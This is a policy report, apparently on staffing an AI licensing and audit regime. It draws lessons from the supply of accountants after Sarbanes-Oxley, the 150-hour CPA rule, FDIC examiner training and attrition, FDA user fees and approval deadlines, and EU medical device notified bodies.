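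Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, about 60% of those registered with the SEC, never had to comply with the auditor requirement. The SEC postponed their deadline to July 2006 and then to July 2007. In December 2006 it delayed their first internal-control audit again, until financial years ending after mid-December 2008, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. Further delays followed, and in July 2010 Congress exempted these companies permanently.

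The SEC justified the delays by the need for better guidance and the cost to small companies, not by a lack of auditors. The delays still affected preparation. GAO suspected in 2006 that some small companies were putting off improvements because they expected an exemption. Those companies were later exempted, so any accounting firm that had hired staff to audit them would have lost money.

### How students responded

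Accounting students responded to the new demand. Firms hired 17% more accounting graduates in 2004, according to AICPA figures cited at the time by DePaul University in Chicago. About 54,000 people graduated in accounting that year, 19% more than in 2000 (Journal of Accountancy, 2005). The AICPA's 2008 report, as summarised by NASBA, the state boards' association, put the number of graduates at more than 64,000, a further rise of 19%, and enrolment at more than 203,000.

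The AICPA credited the act for the later rise. Heads of accounting schools gave a wider range of reasons in Accounting Today's *Accounting enrollments rising*, including the scandals themselves and the state of the economy. The act cannot explain all the growth up to 2004, because many of that year's graduates had entered university before the Enron scandal broke, though some could have switched to accounting partway through their degrees.

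Master's courses responded fastest. The AICPA's 2004 report found that master's degrees in accounting had risen by 30% in a year and bachelor's degrees by only 6%, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2005). A master's student already has a first degree and can finish in a year or two.

While student numbers were rising, enrolment for the CPA licensing exam initially fell enough for the AICPA and the state boards to investigate. The largest classes graduated several years after the act, too late to help with companies' first internal-control audits, but they helped meet a lasting increase in audit work.

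### The fifth year of study

Until the 1980s, a CPA generally needed 120 semester hours of university courses, or about four years. The AICPA wanted 150 because it believed this would attract better candidates and train them better. Florida introduced the requirement in 1983, and in 1988, 84% of voting AICPA members backed it. Fourteen states adopted it in 2000, and Colorado was the last place to begin enforcing it, in 2015.

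Because states acted at different times, Barrios could compare universities in states that had adopted the rule with universities in states that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same period. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log C_{u,t} = \beta\,\text{Rule}_{u,t} + \gamma\,\text{YearBefore}_{u,t} + a_u + b_t + d_u t + \varepsilon_{u,t}$$

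where *C* is the number of people from university *u* who take the CPA exam for the first time in year *t*. The term *a* allows for lasting differences between universities, *b* for events that affect every university in a given year, and *d* for each university's own trend. What remains is random error, ε. The effect of the rule is β, and γ captures any rush to take the exam in the year before the rule applies.

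The data cover 1984 to 2004. The rule reduced the number of first-time candidates by about 15%, after a 21% rise the year before as people hurried to avoid it. Barrios found that the reduction lasted at least the three years he plotted after adoption.

The rule reduced the number of strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four sections at one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A regulator that watched only the pass rate would have missed this loss. In the raw averages, the share of candidates who passed everything rose from 16% to 17% under the rule, while the number who did so fell from 3.75 to 2.87 per university at each sitting.

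A fifth year of study can deter strong candidates because they give up higher earnings to take it. Suppose a year's tuition costs $20,000 and a student could have earned $60,000 by working instead. At a 5% discount rate, a licence must raise pay by about $4,700 a year over a forty-year career to repay the $80,000. If the student could have earned $90,000 in finance or technology, the licence must add about $6,400 a year. The rule therefore made accounting less attractive relative to better-paid careers that did not require the extra year, even if accountants' pay stayed the same.

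### Whether the extra year improved accountants

Supporters of the rule argued that extra study would build skills. Economists also argue for it on the grounds that people willing to spend a fifth year at university may be more capable or more committed. Keating, who took the 150 hours, called them "almost like a test of will".

To test whether the rule produced better accountants, Barrios used the résumés from 11 states. He matched CPAs who had been subject to the rule with CPAs of the same sex who started work in the same year but were not subject to it. The two groups took about as long to be promoted and to become partners. They stayed with employers for similar periods and left public accounting at similar rates, and their job descriptions were equally complex.

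People choose what to put in an online résumé, and promotion is an imperfect measure of how well someone audits. Barrios chose a sample large enough to detect differences of roughly 10 to 25%, so he might have missed a smaller benefit. Still, the measures seem to reflect real differences among accountants, since CPAs with master's degrees were promoted faster. The rule may have shown no benefit partly because candidates could take almost any courses for the extra 30 hours, including ones unrelated to accounting.

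The main disagreement is with an earlier draft of Barrios's own paper, *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, in which CPAs under the rule left public accounting faster, earned more and were more likely to work for a Big Four firm, though they were promoted no faster. The 2021 version has no wage results, and the faster departures disappear once he compares people who started work in the same year. The rule's effect on the number of candidates is better established than its lack of effect on quality, because the drafts differ on quality and several earlier studies of state-level data also found fewer candidates.

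*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland et al., 2023) found that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others. The paper's analysis of parents' income and access to financial aid suggests that cost was part of the reason.

The study gives governments a reason not to judge AI auditors' skill by their years of education. They could instead test candidates on audit tasks or accept supervised experience. A long degree requirement would probably cause a rush of applicants just before it took effect and a shortage soon after, and some of the people lost would be strong candidates with offers from AI developers.

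### Fewer accountants, then a recovery

Exam numbers began to fall steeply only about a year after the 150-hour rule came into force nationwide. CFO.com's *Is accounting's effort to revive the CPA credential and its value too little, too late?* reports that new candidates fell from 48,004 in 2016 to 30,385 in 2020. The rule is unlikely to be the whole cause, since most states had adopted it well over a decade earlier. The AICPA also blames demographic change, the cost of qualifying and students' changing interests.

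Numbers stayed near 30,000 until 2022, jumped to 42,626 in 2023 and fell to 28,082 in 2024. Accounting Today's *Accounting grad numbers continue to decline* (2025) attributes the jump to people hurrying to avoid a change to the exam in 2024, much as they had once hurried to avoid the 150-hour rule. The average for 2023 and 2024 was 35,354, above the level of 2020 to 2022, so the record low in 2024 makes the decline look worse than it was.

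Graduate numbers kept falling for longer. Universities awarded 55,152 accounting degrees in 2023–24, down 6.6% after a 9.6% fall the year before, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The accounting graduate pipeline*. That is close to the 2004 figure, so the growth of the Sarbanes-Oxley years had been lost. Master's degrees had led that growth, but they fell 15% in the latest year, according to CPA Trendlines' *New 20-Year Low in College Accounting Graduates* (2025).

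States responded by offering the bachelor's-only route. The table gives the main dates, with estimates for the last two rows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | New exam candidates fall by 37% |
| Autumn 2023 | Undergraduate enrolment begins to rise |
| Early 2024 | Minnesota's campaign for a new route gathers pace |
| January 2025 | Ohio becomes the first state to pass such a law |
| May 2025 | The AICPA and NASBA add the route to their model law |
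| June 2026 | About 42 states have made the change |
| 2028 | Most students who started in autumn 2024 graduate |
| 2030 | Those who go straight into accounting can qualify as CPAs |

Going Concern's *These Are the Ten States Where CPA Licensure Rules Changed* (2026) traces the serious push for change to Minnesota, which at first disagreed with the AICPA. Within about a year and a half, the AICPA and NASBA had approved a new path to a licence, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA, NASBA approve new CPA licensure path*. By late June 2026 only a few states had yet to act, Hagy (2026) reported in *States overhaul 150-hour rule*. The mayor of Washington, D.C., signed a bill that August, subject to review by Congress, according to Hagy (2026) in *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*. The first new law came about nine years after the number of candidates began to fall, and it will probably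 take another five years to produce many CPAs who chose accounting because of it.

Enrolment recovered before the laws changed. Undergraduate numbers rose by 1.9% in autumn 2023, 11.3% in autumn 2024 and 7.3% in autumn 2025, according to the AICPA's *U.S. Accounting Undergraduate Enrollment Rises for Third Straight Year* (2026). Ohio passed its law only after the largest of these increases. Something else must have started the recovery, even if students expected easier rules. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Student enrollment in accounting continues to rise*, an AICPA executive credited higher starting pay, but gave no figures to show whether it had caught up with pay in finance or technology.

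Four-year programmes had 205,180 accounting students in spring 2026, 8.9% more than a year earlier, as WICPA's *Student enrollment in accounting continues to rise, data shows* (2026) reports. Three years of spring increases add up to about 29%. Accounting enrolment at two-year colleges and similar programmes fell 3.2% to 64,900, according to the AICPA's *U.S. Accounting Undergraduate Enrollment Continues to Outpace Growth Rate for Business Majors*.

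Even after a state creates a new route to the licence, it takes time to become a normal way into the profession. Zuniga told CFO Dive that recruiters still wanted 150 hours, partly because not every state had changed its law. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor in New York, said that students who had already started towards the licence did not know which rules would apply to them. Some training capacity has also been lost, with Champlain College in Vermont starting to close its accounting programme in 2024, when national enrolment was already growing again.

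Zuniga worried that easier entry would eventually produce too many CPAs, the glut that Freeman's cobweb model predicts. This could happen because large classes will graduate from about 2028, and by then firms may need fewer juniors.

### Who pays for training on the job

Training a new graduate takes a lot of an experienced auditor's time, and somebody has to pay for it. The economist Gary Becker distinguished training that is useful only to one employer from general training, which makes a worker more valuable to every employer. Firms have little reason to pay for general training, because a competitor can hire the worker afterwards.

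Suppose a trainee does work worth *p* a year and costs *c* a year to teach and supervise. Once trained, the worker can earn their full value elsewhere, so the firm must pay that much to keep them and makes no profit with which to recover its costs. It will take on the trainee only at a wage *w* that covers those costs from the start:

$$w \leq p - c$$

If a junior auditor does work worth $90,000 and takes $30,000 of senior staff time, the firm can afford to pay $60,000. The trainee pays for the training by accepting a lower salary. In practice, firms can recover some of the cost later, because people do not change jobs as soon as they could earn more elsewhere. CPAs in Barrios's sample stayed in each job for an average of four years. The experience requirement for a licence probably also helps, because it gives trainees a reason to stay until they qualify.

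Professional firms therefore depend on juniors who earn money while they learn. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. He argues that AI threatens this arrangement because it is best at this kind of routine work. If AI reduces the value of the junior auditor's work from $90,000 to $40,000, the firm can afford to pay only $10,000. Few graduates would accept that, so firms could stop producing the experienced people they still need.

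Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill at which someone can check AI's work instead of competing with it. People above the threshold become more productive because they can oversee much more work, while those below it struggle to find the jobs that would have taught them the skills to cross it. As AI improves, the threshold rises, and people need more training before their work is worth what they are paid.

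The hiring data Garicano cites are consistent with this but do not prove it. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, unemployment had risen 30% among new graduates since the pandemic and 18% among all workers. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks 650 million LinkedIn profiles, found a 25% drop in the hiring of new graduates. Garicano calls this the weakest kind of correlation, because companies had also hired too many people in 2021 and were cutting back. A better test would compare junior hiring at firms that adopted AI early with junior hiring at similar firms that adopted it late, as Barrios compared states that adopted the 150-hour rule at different times.

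Accounting firms that answered a survey by the AICPA (2025) hired 11,985 new graduates in 2024, a quarter of whom had not studied accounting. Three-quarters of the firms that recruited that year planned to hire at least as many in 2025. NYSSCPA, the New York society of CPAs, points out that too few firms replied for reliable conclusions. CFO Dive noted in June 2026 that layoffs at some firms, together with AI and other automation, suggested the labour shortage might be easing. Vermont still had a shortage, with about 1,200 CPAs, down from 1,400 in 2019.

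AI may also make training cheaper, though Garicano's argument gives this less weight. If a trainee can learn from AI and bring fewer questions to a senior auditor, *c* falls as well as *p*. Trainees could practise on past audits whose errors are already known. This would help more with knowledge that firms can test than with judging which of a client's explanations to believe. Robert Harris, a graduate about to join Ernst & Young, told CFO Dive that AI cannot make such judgements the way people can. Even if he is right, accountants have traditionally learned judgement by doing the routine work first.

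The new route to the licence replaces a year at university with a second year of work experience. This moves more of the responsibility for training accountants to employers, as the head of Maryland's CPA association told CFO Dive. Candidates will therefore need more junior work just as AI may be making it scarcer. If firms cut junior posts, people could have the right degree and pass the exam but find nowhere to complete their two years of experience.

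Firms that audit AI developers face an extreme version of Becker's problem, because they would be teaching general skills to people whom developers also want to hire and can pay far more. Automating routine audit work, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, would also leave less for trainees to do. Governments could pay part of the cost of training. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training in judgement, according to Garicano. A law could also require each AI audit to include a paid trainee and let the audit firm charge the developer for supervision, so that companies that may later hire the trainees would help pay to train them.

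## Bank examiners and drug reviewers: training experts inside a regulator

When Sarbanes-Oxley created more audit work than the largest accounting firms could handle, they passed clients to smaller firms. A licensing agency cannot pass on its decisions, so it must find, train and keep its own experts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and examines many of the banks, recruits people early in their careers and trains them for years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which some people would copy for AI, must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. It mostly hires scientists and doctors who already have their main qualification.

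### From recruit to commissioned examiner

An FDIC recruit becomes a fully qualified examiner by earning a commission. Until then, as the FDIC describes the job, recruits work on examination teams under more experienced colleagues. They help analyse a bank's finances, discuss the findings with its officials and draft parts of the report. They also attend the FDIC's own schools. Courses in its *Examiner Training Programs* include financial analysis, loan analysis and how to manage an examination. Recruits must meet benchmarks along the way and pass a technical examination.

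*Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2024), by the FDIC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, put the time from hiring to commission at about four years. The 2025 edition put it at about three years, and the FDIC tells applicants it takes three and a half. The programme has changed over time, which may explain some of the difference. In 2012, recruits also had to earn a certificate in dealing with failed banks, according to the FDIC. Those who had not earned a commission by the end of a three-year internship lost their jobs if they did not earn one within another twelve months. Newly commissioned examiners needed another successful year to become eligible for the grade at which the FDIC expected full performance.

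The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which examines how financial companies treat their customers, trains its examiners in much the same way. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The CFPB Can Enhance Certain Aspects of Its Examiner Commissioning Program* (2024) describes coursework, practice on real examinations, a final course and tests. Before they qualify, trainees must also take a turn leading a team as acting examiner in charge. This stage requires real examinations for trainees to lead and experienced examiners to watch them, so an agency cannot speed it up just by adding classrooms.

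Nuclear inspectors usually qualify sooner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes about two years to train a reactor inspector, through courses, self-study, inspections alongside qualified colleagues and an interview with a board of senior staff. Many of its recruits are already engineers, which probably explains part of the difference.

### The cost of losing trainees

The FDIC spends about $400,000 training each examiner, according to Bank Director's *FDIC Staffing Shortages Could Impact Banks* (2023). Banks can use much of what examiners learn, so this is the kind of general training Becker thought employers would be reluctant to pay for.

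Many trainees leave before they qualify. In March 2023 the FDIC found turnover of 15.4% among examiners with two years of training, compared with 4.3% among its other employees with two years of service. The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that resignations among all examiners rose from 38 in 2020 to 83 in 2021, 85 in 2022 and 100 in 2023. Total attrition, including retirements, was only about 6% in 2023, much lower than the turnover among the people in whom the FDIC had recently invested most.

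The FDIC was also at risk of losing the people who could teach its trainees. In 2023, 30% of supervisory examiners were eligible to retire, and the FDIC expected the share to reach 53% by 2027. Among specialists in advanced information technology, it expected the share to rise from 31% to 69%. Many FDIC employees keep working after they become eligible to retire, but an agency that relies on this cannot safely take on more trainees.

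A trainee's salary was between $67,756 and $88,015 in October 2024, according to the FDIC's *Financial Institution Specialist (Compliance), CG-0570-7 Job* (2024). Experienced examiners can earn much more, and one FDIC vacancy notice capped pay at $257,500. The pay gap with banks seems to matter most in the middle of training. Someone interviewed by American Banker thought that people with two or three years' service were the most likely to leave for higher pay. Examiners also accept restrictions that bankers do not. For example, they and their immediate families cannot take certain loans from banks that the FDIC supervises.

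The number who leave for banks is uncertain. About a quarter of the departing employees who answered the FDIC's exit surveys were going to banks or elsewhere in the private sector. But only 38% of those who left between 2013 and 2019 completed the survey, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Management of Employee Talent* (2021). People who leave for the industry they used to examine may be less willing than others to give their reasons.

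Turnover makes each commissioned examiner more expensive than the $400,000 figure suggests, because the agency also pays for trainees who never qualify. If training costs *k* dollars a year, lasts *n* years and keeps a share *r* of its trainees each year, the cost per commissioned examiner is

$$C = k\,\frac{1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}}{r^n}$$

The table assumes a cost of $100,000 a year and the same turnover in every year of training.

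| Length of training | Trainees who leave each year | Recruits needed for 100 commissions | Cost per commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15.4% | 195 | $618,000 |
| 4 years | 4.3% | 119 | $447,000 |
| 3 years | 15.4% | 165 | $423,000 |
| 3 years | 4.3% | 114 | $328,000 |

When turnover is high, shortening the programme by a year saves slightly more than reducing turnover to the level of other staff, but only if the shorter programme produces equally good examiners.

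### Late examinations and failed banks

When the FDIC is short of examiners, it postpones other work to complete the regular on-site bank examinations that federal law requires. Its Office of Inspector General found that 53 of 71 examinations of regional service providers, which run computer systems and other services for banks, were late, 14 of them by more than three years. They were late mainly because the FDIC had assigned its limited staff to legally required examinations.

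The shortage of examiners affected the main examinations of Signature Bank in New York, which failed in March 2023. Since 2020, 40% of the posts for examining the safety of large banks in the FDIC's New York office had been vacant or held by temporary staff. The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that some of the temporary examiners had little experience with large banks. The FDIC's chief risk officer concluded that the vacancies and gaps in skills had delayed the discovery of the bank's weaknesses.

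Washington Federal Bank for Savings, a Chicago bank, failed in 2017 after widespread fraud. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had considered it low-risk and relied on inexperienced examiners and trainees, according to Bank Director. Sending trainees to apparently safe institutions is a sensible way to give them practice, but they may be the least likely to notice that an institution has been wrongly classed as safe.

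An agency with enough experts can still act late if superiors ignore them or if the experts expect to be overruled. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, told American Banker that policies under earlier administrations may have made some examiners reluctant to press their concerns. After the 2023 bank failures, GAO reviewed how three banking regulators escalate examiners' concerns.

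### A district that lost its supervisors

It is usually hard to tell whether a lack of supervisors makes banks take more risks, because troubled banks may attract more scrutiny and regulators may struggle to recruit where the economy is already weak. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found a case where supervisors left for an unrelated reason. In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport. It supervised the region's savings and loan associations, lenders that traditionally specialise in home mortgages.

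Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and together they had to supervise nearly 500 institutions. Before the move, the bank's president had warned that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market".

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered savings and loans in the district with those elsewhere, which faced the same regulations but kept their supervisors. They used difference-in-differences, the method Barrios later applied to accountants. Before the move, risky property investments followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, their share of assets grew by up to five percentage points more in the district that had lost its supervisors.

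Commercial banks in the same states had different supervisors and showed no similar rise in risky investment. A falling oil price would probably have affected them too, since Texas depended heavily on oil. The pattern also ended once examiners arrived from elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the loss of supervisors mattered, although today's banks and AI developers might respond differently.

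The district took at least two years to recover. The government ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983, which made recruitment harder. In 1984, trainees made up about twice as large a share of examiners in the district as they did nationwide. In early 1986, ten other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. Many institutions had not had a full examination for two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76% from the previous calendar year.

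A later version of the research, summarised by Bank Director, estimated that the gap caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars. Training replacements for all 37 people who resigned would cost about $15 million at the FDIC's recent figure of $400,000 each. That is a small fraction of the losses, but the replacements would still have needed years to qualify.

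### The FDIC shrinks again

The FDIC began to expand its workforce after the bank failures of 2023. In early 2025, a new administration froze federal hiring and planned to let agencies hire one person for every four who left. The FDIC withdrew job offers to bank examiners, and by March it had dismissed about 162 probationary employees. A person who lost an offer then would have earned a commission in about 2028, so part of the effect on the supply of commissioned examiners has yet to appear.

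In April 2025 the FDIC announced a plan to cut about 1,250 positions, according to its Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Succession Management and Employee Retention Efforts* (2025). The inspector general had been studying how the agency keeps its staff, but suspended the work until the reorganisation was further along. The office's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) reports that the workforce shrank by 20% in the year to 1 January 2026, from over 6,300 to just over 5,000, and that 17% of the remaining staff could retire during 2026.

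The FDIC says it still has enough examiners to complete every full examination the law requires. It has also reduced its other work. It now examines most banks with assets between $350 million and $3 billion less often for consumer compliance, and it will assign fewer full-time examiners to those with $10 billion to $30 billion. The number of banks to examine is also falling.

These changes may be reasonable while most banks are healthy, but the FDIC can cut examinations within months and needs about three years to train the examiners to restore them. The FDIC Office of Inspector General warned that new risks could appear quickly and require more frequent and rigorous examinations. An AI licensing agency could face the same problem if it based its staffing on the number of models awaiting a decision in a quiet year.

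### Companies pay for faster drug reviews

Drug approvals in the United States had fallen behind by 1992 because the FDA lacked staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the FDA charge companies applying for approval and spend the money on drug reviews. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress also had to maintain its own funding, so that the fees would add to tax money instead of replacing it.

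Olson records in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the planned fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996. The FDA planned to use the money to add about 600 staff over five years. By the end of that period, it was supposed to complete 90% of its reviews within six months for the drugs it considered most urgent and within twelve months for the rest. It later shortened the twelve-month deadline to ten months.

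The FDA can meet its deadline for a decision without approving the drug, by telling the company what is wrong with its application. The company can then answer and start another round of review, so deadlines can make the FDA respond sooner without bringing a drug to market sooner.

The median time to approve a standard drug fell from a little over two years in 1993 to a little over one year in 2001. Olson credits the reform with a 50% increase in the speed of review, which would shorten a 24-month review to 16 months.

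### More staff or a new source of money

The new law brought extra staff, industry money and deadlines at the same time, so the fall in review times alone does not show which of them worked. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tried to separate the effect of staff numbers from that of the source of funds. They studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and controlled for differences among the companies. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than where it came from.

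The timing supports this conclusion. The number of reviewers had been growing rapidly for about five years before the law took effect, because Congress had increased the FDA's budget, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people," said Mark Fendrick, a senior member of the research team.

The study does not show that every additional 100 people would save another 3.3 months. At that rate, 600 extra staff would have cut almost 20 months, which is more than the median fell between 1993 and 2001. The first reviewers an understaffed agency hires probably clear a backlog, leaving less delay for later ones to remove. The 843 applications also provide far fewer than 843 independent tests of the effect of staffing, because staff numbers vary by year and many companies apply in the same year.

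Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times were already falling by 1.7% a year before the law. That trend is too slow to explain the later improvement, since at that rate it would take about 24 years to shorten reviews by a third. But the earlier growth in staff may have taken several years to affect approvals, because new reviewers had to learn the work and finish old applications.

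Carpenter and colleagues' result suggests that a licensing agency could review applications quickly with ordinary public funding. Fees are still useful if a legislature will not provide enough tax money. Their political advantage is that companies waiting for a decision have a reason to support a larger agency, though this also gives those companies influence over it. By 2008, drug manufacturers were paying for more than half of the FDA's drug review budget.

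### Approvals just before the deadline

If reviewers work to a deadline, they will make many decisions just before it. This is harmless if the deadline only keeps applications from sitting idle, but dangerous if reviewers approve drugs while they still have unanswered questions about safety.

Another study by Carpenter, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, examined drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before their deadlines. In the figures first published, companies later withdrew these drugs for safety reasons 5.5 times as often as drugs approved at other times. The FDA was also 4.4 times as likely to add its strongest warning to their labels, Insurance Journal reported.

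The FDA disputed the findings because its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation there, denied that deadlines affected safety. She called the deadlines "guidelines", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, which also reports that another senior official authorised managers in 2008 to miss a deadline if necessary. That permission may have reduced the pressure on reviewers from then on, but it does not show how they behaved in earlier years.

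Even with correct approval dates, drugs approved just before the deadline could have caused more harm because they were riskier from the start, rather than because reviewers rushed. An easy application might take eight months, while one with ambiguous trial results might keep reviewers busy until month twelve. The best comparison is with difficult drugs that the FDA approved soon after the deadline. If those were safer, rushed decisions would explain the harm better than difficult applications would.

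Some patient and consumer groups feared that drugs in general had become less safe after 1992, according to GAO (2002). A congressional committee had requested GAO's review while it considered renewing the fees, and the review also covered the workload and attrition of FDA reviewers. The FDA replied to GAO that there had been no "real" increase in the rate of withdrawals, according to the Pink Sheet's *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003). Wolfe (2014), a founder of the health research group at the consumer organisation Public Citizen, blamed both industry money and the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that accompanied the fees and their renewal every five years.

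Withdrawals are an imperfect measure of safety, because a regulator that watches drugs more carefully after approval may withdraw more of them. Faster approval also helps patients who need a new treatment. Berndt and colleagues found little evidence on whether the FDA was too fast or too slow overall, partly because the benefits and harms of speed are hard to measure. The case against deadlines is unproven, but the clustering is a good reason to let reviewers pause a deadline while an important safety question is open.

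An AI licensing agency would find it harder than the FDA does to learn from its mistakes. Doctors report side effects, and researchers can compare patients who took a drug with those who did not. A rare but catastrophic misuse of an AI model might happen without any such warning, so the agency could rush its reviews for years before anyone saw the harm.

### What money can buy

Higher pay could quickly help a regulator keep more of its trainees. In the four-year example above, cutting annual turnover from 15.4% to 4.3% saves $171,000 for each examiner who earns a commission. The FDIC would break even if it achieved that cut by paying every trainee about $38,000 more a year, a rise of 43 to 57% on the salaries it advertised in 2024. Low trainee pay can therefore cost a regulator more than it saves, though nobody knows whether a raise of this size would reduce turnover that much, and matching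 AI developers' salaries would cost far more.

Funding also lets a regulator add staff quickly when qualified people exist elsewhere. The FDA could hire doctors, chemists and statisticians because universities and hospitals had spent years training them. Dallas could borrow 250 people because ten other districts had staff with the right experience. A new AI agency could hire machine-learning researchers in the same way, but it could not borrow experienced licensing staff because it would be the only office of its kind in the country.

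Experience is harder to get quickly. The temporary examiners sent to Signature Bank could start work immediately, but that did not give them years of practice with large banks. Since experts can supervise only so many beginners at once, an agency has to pay for extra staff before it needs them, which is hard to justify when everything seems to be going well.

Industry funding does not protect that capacity from political decisions. The FDIC is funded by premiums from banks, yet the federal hiring freeze applied to it. At the FDA, where companies pay for much of the review work, managers dismissed recently hired staff in February 2025 and within days asked some of them to return. The following month the health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs. It promised to spare drug reviewers, but they depend on colleagues who manage their computer systems, meetings and records.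 Congress must next renew the drug fees by the end of September 2027. A law that made AI developers pay for their own licensing would need to guarantee that the agency could fill the posts they were paying for.

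## Medical device assessors in the European Union: new rules with too few assessors

The European Union relies on notified bodies to assess medical devices. These are mostly private organisations that charge manufacturers for assessing their products and factories, whereas the FDA reviews new drugs with its own staff. Except for the lowest-risk devices, a manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body before it can put the CE mark on a product and sell it in the EU. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations would be similar to notified bodies.

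In 2017 the EU replaced its old directives on medical devices with much stricter rules. Notified bodies had to qualify again, and so did devices that had been on sale for years. At first there were too few assessors for the work, and the EU repeatedly gave manufacturers more time. By 2025 the bodies were laying off assessors.

### How a body gets permission to certify

Under the rules reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Chapter IV — Notified Bodies*, a member state that wants notified bodies must appoint an authority to assess, designate and monitor them. Designation is formal permission to certify particular kinds of device. National regulators, the European Commission and the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, set up a joint team to review each application, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*. After an on-site assessment and follow-up checks,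 the national authority can designate the body. Monitoring continues after designation, and the European Commission's *Member States summaries of the annual reports* (2026) covers the monitoring and on-site assessments of 2025.

Designation takes a long time. NBOG's *Best Practice Guide 2017-1* (2017), official advice on designation, told existing bodies to apply at least 18 months before the old directives ended. Citeline's *EU Notified Body Designation Process* reported a wait of 20 months. A body cannot accept applications under the new rules until its designation takes effect, so it must employ qualified people before it earns anything from the new certificates.

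### What a reviewer must have studied and practised

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, sets requirements for each kind of assessor. A product reviewer, who judges the technical file for a device, needs a relevant degree and four years' professional experience in healthcare products or related work. At least two of those years must involve the device, its technology or the scientific questions under review. A site auditor, who inspects a manufacturer's quality management system, also needs a degree and four years' experience, including two in quality management. Each assessment body also needs clinicians to challenge the manufacturer's clinical evidence.

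Recruits who meet these requirements still need 12 to 18 months of training, according to Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies. A school-leaver would need about nine years to qualify, including a four-year degree, while an engineer already in the industry could be ready in little more than a year. Notified bodies therefore depend heavily on hiring experienced people from industry.

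People can also gain the required experience inside a notified body. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025) suggests at least five full reviews of technical files for the relevant kind of device, over at least two years. Reviewers without good records of their past work should do five under close supervision, for example as "mirror reviews", in which the trainee and an experienced reviewer assess the same file at the same time and the experienced reviewer then judges the trainee's work. Training ten people this way for one kind of device would take fifty full reviews by experienced staff.

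Bodies had to check every existing assessor against the new criteria because the Medical Device Coordination Group did not let them carry over old authorisations automatically. The group did let people count files they had reviewed under the old directives as experience. Otherwise, hardly anyone could have qualified through casework before the new system had cases. AI auditors have no earlier regime to draw on, so an AI law might have to accept voluntary evaluations as qualifying experience.

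Assessors who come from industry may not assess a former employer for three years, and may never assess a device they helped to design or make. These rules have little effect on the bodies, which have more than 13,000 clients between them. If an audit law covered only five frontier developers, the same three-year rule would bar an auditor hired from one of them from assessing a fifth of the clients.

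### Fewer bodies and more work

Brennan (2020) reported in *Updated* that only nine bodies had been designated under the MDR by January 2020, nearly three years after the EU adopted it. Of the 49 bodies designated under the old directives, 40 had applied for designation under the MDR. The new rules were due to take effect that May, but the EU postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. Even after they took effect, manufacturers could keep selling many existing devices under their old certificates until May 2024.

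The next table combines Team-NB's counts of bodies with totals from the *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The Austrian National Public Health Institute produced the study for the Commission by compiling surveys of the bodies.

| Date of survey | Bodies at the end of the previous year | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 18 | 2,721 | 340 |
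| April 2022 | 25 | 6,188 | 1,069 |
| March 2023 | 36 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 42 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| June 2024 | 42 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2025 | 50 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The number of bodies did not pass the old total of 49 until 2024, and it is also a poor measure of capacity. In Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), two of the 41 bodies had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

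By February 2026, there had been almost 15,000 more applications than certificates. This difference does not measure how many devices are waiting for a first decision, because the applications include about 9,700 for changes to existing certificates and some that manufacturers withdrew or bodies refused. One application can also lead to several certificates.

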